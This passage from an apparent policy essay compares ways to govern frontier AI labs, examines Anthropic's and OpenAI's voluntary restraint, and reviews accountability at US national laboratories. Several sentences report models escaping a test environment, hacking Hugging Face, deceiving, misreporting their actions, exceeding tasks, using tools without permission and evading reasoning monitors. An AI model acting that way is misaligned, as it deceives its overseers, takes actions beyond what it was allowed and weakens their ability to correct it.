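A government can also gain control of AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft nationalization" and predicts that the United States will proceed in three stages. Officials would first get information through reports and model tests, then gain a say over risky training runs and releases. Finally, they would bring companies into classified work and give them priority access to chips and electricity. An outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

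The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that a shift towards government control was already under way. A direct takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution, and the companies are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer services. A company can do classified work, report to officials and give the government priority in a crisis while remaining private. But the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that nobody had settled who could halt a release. Government control may also grow through contracts and improvised decisions without the public debate that a nationalisation bill would cause.

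Shareholdings could be part of the same process. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI floated giving the government a 5% stake days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, and that the government already held 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. When asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

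A small stake in an AI company gives the state little control over it and some reason not to use its other powers. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion, which would be worth $60 billion. If delaying a model took 10% off the company's value, the government would lose $6 billion. A 50% stake would give the government more power to stop a model, but the same fall in value would lose it $150 billion.

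### Private companies with owners around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies and encouraging people worldwide to buy shares. The companies would have stronger internal governance and follow a government's rules for responsible development, with international agreements added where feasible. The plan also aims to reduce the risk of expropriation, which makes it nearly the opposite of Ackerman's plan.

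Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo partly resembles. He says he does not hold it with great conviction. Its advantage is that property rights and company law already exist, while a national project or a new international body would have to prove itself. Foreigners who owned part of a leading developer might also have less reason to fear being shut out of its benefits.

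But a shareholder in Lagos may want profits as much as one in New York, and rich investors can buy more votes than poor ones. Spreading the shares more widely changes who profits without giving the company a reason to slow down. Bostrom's design would have to rely mainly on the government's rules for restraint, so in this respect it is a form of regulation.

| Design | Who owns the models | Who could order a halt | Who oversees the owner |
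|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure (Ackerman) | The US government | Presumably the president | Congress and the courts |
| Half-ownership (Sanders) | A public fund and private shareholders | The commission, through its votes | The Senate confirms its members |
| Public AI (Sitaraman and Pascal) | The state owns its models, companies own theirs | The agency, for public models only | Congress |
| National project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | The US government | The board, project leaders or technical staff | The board and internal auditors |
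| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Governments and companies jointly | National regulators | An international agency |
| Soft nationalisation | Private companies | Unsettled | Congress and the courts, case by case |
| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Directors, or the government under its rules | The government and shareholders |

### Power and military use

Critics fear that a government in sole control of the most capable AI could use it against opponents at home and abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for dealing with a power grab by insiders in the project. Supporters reply that a few chief executives already hold similar power and that voters cannot dismiss them. This is a fair answer for public AI, which leaves private rivals in place, but it is much weaker for a single national project, because the government might use the AI to avoid losing the next election.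 Sharing control among allies would help, provided the American president could not override them.

State ownership would also remove a private company's ability to refuse military work. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A state laboratory could hardly refuse the government that owned it. Supporters of state ownership can reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable, and that private ownership does little to keep AI civilian anyway. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The reply has merit, but it depends on legislators setting limits. If they don't, a company's refusal may be the only limit on military use.

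### Rival approaches and scarce experts

A single project could commit a country to one mistaken approach. To reduce that risk, Hastings-Woodhouse would assign a separate team to each line of safety research and merge the teams only if one line looked especially promising. That would preserve some variety, although all the teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and computing power.

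The Chinese government has far more leverage over private firms than Washington does, yet The Cairo Review finds that it prefers to steer AI companies through procurement, licensing and access to computing power rather than seize them. A seized company might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. If this risk makes the Chinese government hesitate, the US government probably has more reason to, because American researchers can leave more easily.

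Building a public laboratory from nothing would be harder still. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, considers staffing the biggest obstacle to the Vanderbilt plan. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood says no such people exist in AI, because private companies want the same skills and pay more for them. He thinks the government would need to offer competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports high performers.

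Lockwood also points out that the Department of Energy already builds leading supercomputers through contractors and technology companies. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, so this arrangement could ease the staff shortage. But it would also bring back some of the private interests that public ownership was supposed to remove, because contractors want to keep their contracts.

### Whether a state project would speed up the race

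A national project may alarm rival governments even if its managers intend to be careful. The Cairo Review warns that China and the United States each see the other's closer ties with AI companies as evidence of militarisation. Chinese analysts, for example, have cited Anthropic's engineers working inside the National Security Agency. If the United States announced a Manhattan Project for AI, China would have much stronger evidence and could speed up its own work.

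Supporters can reply that the race is already happening and that only governments can negotiate a treaty to end it. A state that owned every frontier developer could also carry out a pause without passing a law. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop ways to verify an international agreement and to keep open the option of abandoning rapid development. Better security would also make a pause more attractive, because a leader has less to gain from pausing if it expects its work to be stolen soon. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, suggesting that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models.

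These are good reasons to think that a state project could stop more easily than a group of competing companies, but much weaker reasons to think that it would want to. The commission that proposed the Manhattan Project model did so to beat China, and politicians who funded a project for that purpose would probably see a pause as a failure. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board would face its hardest decision when a model looked dangerous and intelligence agencies thought a rival was close behind.

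## Whether companies have restrained themselves

Regulation and public ownership would be less urgent if competing companies held back on their own. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that they won't do so for long, if at all. Since 2023 the leading developers have made enough promises and built enough dangerous models that their conduct can be compared with this prediction.

### Promises to the White House

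In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments carried no penalties of their own. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

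*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on their commitments, giving credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

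A score of zero means that the public could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company guarded its models badly, since it may have had good reasons to keep its defences secret. A high score is also little evidence of safety. OpenAI ranked first, but its models hacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. The scores also cannot show that competition caused the failures, because some commitments were too vague for anyone to say what would count as keeping them.

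### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was more specific. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A 2024 revision restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Both versions allowed exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad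 actor developing AI recklessly. Under the 2024 version, it might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to study safety. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

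Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances depend on its competitors. In the table, "highly capable" describes a model that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happen in one year.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
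| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | Nothing about delay |

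The policy does not list the situation in the bottom row, and its promises do not cover it. That situation is probably the most common one in a close race. Even if every rival is careful, Anthropic has to be able to tell that they are. If there are four such rivals and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 24% chance of getting it about all four.

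Anthropic kept its old promise for 29 months and withdrew it before it became expensive to keep. It says in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but that higher levels looked much harder. The post cites a RAND report that calls the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Withdrawing the promise at this point is close to what advocates of binding rules would expect, although the company was anticipating competitive pressure and had not yet lost business by pausing.

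The post also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not demonstrate danger either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Federal politics had also turned against regulation. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been less honest than retreating openly.

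Version 3.0 also added some accountability. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. But the chief executive and another company official decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. Anthropic can rewrite these rules, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

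In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework like the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. If every company has such a clause, one reckless competitor can lead them all to lower their standards. A committee of OpenAI's board has the authority to delay a release, but its members answer to the same company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design. It includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

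### Holding back Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic released a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. According to MacRumors (2026), it did so because the model could exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. No law required this and no rival had agreed to do the same, so competition does not always defeat voluntary restraint.

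Restraint probably cost Anthropic only a modest amount, though the amount is hard to measure. Anthropic gave up general sales, but it charged partners 12.5 times as much per token as it later charged for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, and many ordinary customers might not have paid that price. The company did not visibly suffer, either. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at more than $11.5 billion, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI. By June Anthropic was offering Fable 5, a stronger model with some uses restricted, so the public waited about two months for a model of this class.

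The AI Security Institute tested the model independently, so outsiders could check the reason for this restraint better than in most cases. It was hard to tell whether limiting access prevented real attacks. OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 was more widely available, so a criminal who was denied access to the restricted model could try that one instead.

Anthropic's example may have mattered more than the delay itself. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with the Mythos release. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its scaling policy within months of the policy's first version. Amodei hoped for this kind of imitation in a "race to the top", but companies can just as easily copy a competitor that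 loosens its restraints.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI went further than limiting access and briefly stopped some of its training. In early August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold.

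The company wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring, for example, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike the delay from a pause, this use of computing power continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The restraint on speed was much shorter. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing the hold, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It began a second halt on September 20 after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. The common limit in Gan's illustrative model slowed all three companies by 51 months, compared with a few weeks of restraint at one company here.

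Outsiders could partly check OpenAI's reason for the pause, because Hugging Face, a victim of the attack, knew that it had happened. The pause itself was harder to verify. Liu reports that sceptics asked what evidence the public would see beyond OpenAI's own judgement. Some suspected that other companies might learn to blame safety for disappointing training runs, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety problem from a poor result.

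### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (Lü, 2026), a second Yicai article, adds that the model sometimes misreported its own actions and tried to use outside tools without clear permission.

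OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a scheduled product that it expected to be a major improvement, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than any written policy. But OpenAI had other new products, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

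A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A business that gave it access to company files could easily be the first one harmed, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. Mythos Preview is closer to a model that serves its buyers well but helps criminals attack other people, and withholding such a model takes more self-sacrifice.

OpenAI published the safety report for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz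 found the similar scores worrying because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned.

The report's highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the shelved GPT-6.1. They therefore do not show how far OpenAI corrected the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, or whether it applied the same standard in November as in September. Independent researchers cannot settle these questions by testing GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never released it.

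### "Not a safe AI company"

In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this was a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the statement's main charge, that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change to Anthropic's scaling policy. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop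 faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

Anthropic had answered much of this before the statement appeared. In its February policy, it argued that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. In August it said that it was still committed to developing AI safely, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The argument about stopping alone is reasonable, but it would justify almost any speed as long as one rival was less careful. The claim about safeguards depends on how well they work, which outsiders can only partly judge.

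It is fair to accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause, and the company does warn about AI while racing to develop it. But this doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker standards if a rival is careless, and a company may have broken no promise to pause only because it never made one.

### What might explain the same conduct

Competitive pressure is the simplest explanation for the February change, and Anthropic gives it as the main reason. Semafor relays an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The text of the policy also supports this explanation, which matters because a company has an interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic removed the duty to stop even if its rivals continued, but kept duties to delay when it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

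Pressure explains the events of August less well. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Only OpenAI paused, although it was behind on revenue and its quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. In the race experiment described earlier, people who fell behind tended to take more risks. But revenue may be the wrong measure of who was behind. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and a company with a stronger model in reserve risks less by waiting.

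OpenAI's decisions to slow down followed new evidence, as they should have if the company had come to see the danger differently. It acted after the Hugging Face attack, after the finding about Astra's cyber abilities, and again after the September escape. Anthropic's change in February fits this explanation poorly, because the company said only that the danger was harder to measure than expected, not that it had shrunk.

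Some of the timing also points to fear of regulation. As TechSpot pointed out, little more than a week before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. But by OpenAI's account, it had restricted the use of its models in research immediately after the July incident, before Sanders's warning. The warning therefore cannot explain that first step, though it may have affected what OpenAI announced later. Less than two months before Anthropic weakened its policy, California had started to penalise large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. However, Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, so avoiding these penalties is a less likely motive.

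A reputation for care can be worth money because it may reassure business customers and investors, and it helps to keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but would have lost even more researchers without the pause. Several senior people in safety and ethics had already left. OpenAI told Axios first about its slower release of Astra, which suggests that it wanted the credit. It is harder to explain as marketing Anthropic's refusal of some military uses, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

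OpenAI may also have had more ordinary motives for pausing training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing power. A halt in training could free some chips for paying customers. Nothing shows that OpenAI paused for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to rule it out.

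In some cases, the evidence favors one of these explanations over another. Competition explains the change in Anthropic's written policy better than a lower estimate of the danger does, and new evidence of danger explains OpenAI's first halt better than Sanders's threat does. Genuine concern for safety and concern for reputation are much harder to tell apart, because both lead a company to delay a model and say it did so for safety. Internal documents might show which mattered more, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some of them public. A company could also publish its standard for release in advance and let an independent tester apply it, so that anyone could see whether the standard changed when a rival caught up.

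In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If companies reported it honestly, outsiders could see roughly when one of them slowed down, but not whether it did so for safety or because it had run into trouble.

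## How national laboratories and AI companies are held to account

A US energy secretary can order the director of a weapons laboratory to explain why it has stopped work. The public has no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic, which is one reason some people want the state to own frontier AI. Since the 1940s, the US government has owned laboratories that handle dangerous technology, and their record shows how much accountability public ownership has brought in practice.

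### Who owns and runs a national laboratory

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons, and most of the others do civilian science. The government generally owns the buildings and equipment, but contractors run 16 of the laboratories and employ the scientists. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. The use of contractors dates from the Manhattan Project, and the Department of Energy credits it with much of the laboratories' vitality.

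A contractor may be a university, a company or a non-profit. Contracts run for up to five years, but the department can keep renewing them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

The Department of Energy sets each laboratory's mission, and Congress funds the laboratories every year. For 2024, Congress gave the department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, $8.24 billion for its science programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Congress can stop a project by refusing to fund it. In 2007 the department chose Livermore's design for a new nuclear warhead, but Congress provided no development money for 2008 or 2009, and the programme ended. Congress cannot use this power to stop a model that a company develops with its investors' money.

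Contractors must disclose their work fully to the department and avoid conflicts of interest, and department staff at each site supervise daily operations. An inspector general investigates fraud and mismanagement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the department for Congress, and congressional committees can call officials to testify. On paper, these arrangements provide the information, judgement and consequences that accountability requires. But the watchdogs are not fully independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general, along with those of more than a dozen other agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law.

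Staff who do secret work need a security clearance. The requirement protects weapon designs, but it also gives officials a way to remove critics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then owned the laboratories, revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The commission cited his character and associations, but its hearing also covered his advice against building the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

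### Whether the department can punish a contractor

The department's main threat to a laboratory's operator is to give the contract to someone else. GAO's *Contract Reform* found in 2003 that the department had opened laboratory contracts to competition mainly when the operator was a for-profit company or performed badly, or when the laboratory's mission changed.

The threat of losing the contract to run Los Alamos did not prevent serious failures there, and the University of California stayed involved in managing the laboratory. The university had run it since 1943. Two computer hard drives went missing there in 2000. In 2003 the Department of Energy decided to make the university compete for the contract. The laboratory closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The university won the contract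 in 2005 in partnership with Bechtel, an engineering company. In 2014 a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed wrongly burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. The department let the contract end, and the university returned in 2018 as a member of the next partnership.

The department changed the contractor twice, and each contractor included the same university. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and most of the staff stay whoever holds the contract. A government that relied on two or three AI companies might find it just as hard to dismiss one.

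People who have studied the laboratories disagree about whether the Department of Energy supervises them too little or too much. GAO has listed the department's contract management as at high risk of waste and abuse since the early 1990s, although it narrowed the listing in 2009. Since 2002 the department has also relied more on information that contractors collect about themselves. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned that the department needed to check whether the contractors' systems for collecting this information could catch problems before they happened. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because it leaves most testing to developers.

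In the same year, three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that hundreds of department employees were double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. Gallo reports that the think tanks wanted the department to give laboratories more freedom and punish the ones that misused it. Both complaints can be true, because an official can approve every purchase and still miss a badly packed drum. Routine approvals take up time without showing which work is dangerous.

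### A commission that promoted what it regulated

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the bomb programme from the army. A 1954 law also required it to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. A history hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors today, calls these functions in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". The AEC gave priority to its military and promotional work, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

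The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a powerful committee with nine members from each house of Congress, oversaw the AEC. By law the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee wrote the legislation that governed the AEC. Its members could therefore see secret work and act on what they saw, whereas most legislators cannot do both with AI.

The committee did correct one early abuse. In June 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers warned that they could not be sure an experimental reactor near Detroit would operate safely. The AEC withheld their report and approved construction. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, found out and objected, and within about 15 months Congress required the AEC to publish such reports and hold public hearings. The reactor was still built, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

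But committee members also wanted nuclear power to succeed, and some pressed the AEC to build reactors faster. In 1964 and 1965 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the AEC, calculated that the worst reactor accident could be far more destructive than an earlier study had estimated. The AEC did not publish the results until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety assumptions. By then outside critics had been attacking the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting for a decade.

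According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that broke up the AEC to October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January, about 20 years after Congress gave the AEC both jobs. The AEC's staff and the Joint Committee had known about the safety disputes for most of that time, and either the commissioners or the committee could have acted sooner. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

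The break-up solved the problem only for commercial reactors. The weapons laboratories and factories went to a new research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which both ran them and judged for itself whether they were safe.

### Experiments on patients

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium supplied by Los Alamos to learn how the body excretes it. Most of the patients did not know what the doctors were giving them.

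Officials knew about the injections from the start. In April 1947 an AEC official told colleagues not to release any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The AEC's general manager wrote that year that doctors must obtain patients' informed consent, but few researchers seem to have heard of the rule. A 1974 internal inquiry found that consent had been lacking, and a 1986 congressional report described the injections, but neither led to compensation.

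In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, named several of the patients. Within weeks Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary ordered her department to open its files, and President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in January 1994. The committee reported in October 1995, half a century after the first injection. It identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974, though most used small doses that were unlikely to hurt anyone. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to twelve victims of plutonium or uranium injections or their families. By then most of the doctors and officials responsible were dead or retired.

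The AEC, its successors and several members of Congress had the power to act. The facts about consent had been in government files since 1974 and in a published report since 1986, so secrecy explains only part of the delay. Public pressure grew after a newspaper published the victims' names and a secretary who had no part in the original decisions took office.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver run by Rockwell International, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. It had the same owner and the same kind of contract as the national laboratories. In 1986 an internal Department of Energy memo warned that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal. The department could have stopped the work or withheld Rockwell's bonuses, but warhead production depended on the plant, and the department kept paying them.

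On June 6, 1989, FBI agents and environmental inspectors raided the plant with a search warrant. One part of the federal government had to search another's plant to learn what was happening there. The department suspended plutonium work later that year and replaced Rockwell. In March 1992 the company pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million, a record fine for hazardous waste at the time but less than the bonuses it had collected for running the plant.

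No individual went to prison. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge employees of both Rockwell and the department, but prosecutors refused. The jurors then wrote their own report, and a judge released only an edited version. The search came three years after the internal warning, and the guilty plea came almost six years after it. Workers finished cleaning the site in 2005, at a public cost of about $7 billion.

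State governments had little power over the Department of Energy. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the department for past violations at a uranium plant, as it could a private company, because the federal government was immune from such fines. Congress removed that immunity for hazardous waste violations in October.

### A safety board that cannot give orders

Congress had begun to look for an outside check on the weapons complex before the raid. In 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster, it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can inspect weapons facilities, demand documents and publish recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or close a building. The energy secretary must answer each recommendation in public but may reject it.

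This lets the board obtain information and pass judgement, but not directly impose consequences. The arrangement may still work if officials fear a public rebuke. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos stopped most work in the laboratory's plutonium building after the board and other experts criticised its precautions against an accidental chain reaction. Some of the work did not restart for about three years. A private company that closed its main production line for that long would probably have lost its customers, so public ownership made a long halt easier in this case.

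The board's access also depends on politics. In May 2018 the department issued an order that restricted which sites and documents the board could see. Board members and communities near the laboratories objected, but only Congress could overrule the department, which it did in December 2019.

### Who pays when a contractor causes harm

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of commercial reactor owners, also protects the Department of Energy's contractors. If a contractor's work causes a nuclear accident, the government compensates the victims, up to a cap, even when the contractor was grossly negligent. Congress has extended the scheme to 2065.

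This protection cost taxpayers $375 million at Rocky Flats. In 1990, nearby landowners sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, which had run the plant before Rockwell, for contaminating their property. The companies settled 26 years later, in 2016, and the department reimbursed them for the full amount, which was about 20 times Rockwell's criminal fine.

Like the reactor owners of the 1950s, contractors might have refused to work without this protection, but it removes most of their financial reason to be careful. In 1988 Congress partly made up for this by allowing the department to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, though it exempted several non-profit operators, including the University of California, from paying the fines. A 2005 law ended the exemption but limited a non-profit's fines in any year to the fee it earned.

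Suing the government directly is even harder. People who lived downwind of the Nevada bomb tests sued over cancers, and a judge upheld ten of their claims in 1984. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because federal law does not allow damages for officials' policy judgements. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, 39 years after the tests began.

### How AI companies answer for their conduct

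An AI company chooses its own goals and can drop a customer. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2025 it withdrew the promise, which no outside body could enforce. A national laboratory's contractor can also walk away, but the department would hire another to do the same work.

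Directors have the legal power to stop an executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had authority and some information, but the company's value depended on employees who could go elsewhere. Shareholders may have even less influence at companies such as Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold special shares that give them most of the votes.

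Directors of American companies have a legal duty to watch for serious dangers, but courts rarely hold them liable for failing to do so. One of the few successful suits followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders argued that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the victims' families. Such suits protect the company's value, so they address harm to outsiders only when that harm has also cost the company money.

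Employees and journalists can hold a company to account much faster. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements that month. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, the people affected could speak for themselves, and the company was competing for researchers who might care how it treated them. None of these conditions holds for someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

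Outsiders have also learned about AI companies from lawsuits. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI put years of private emails between its founders into court files. A prospectus such as Anthropic's also informs the public, but it covers what matters to investors.

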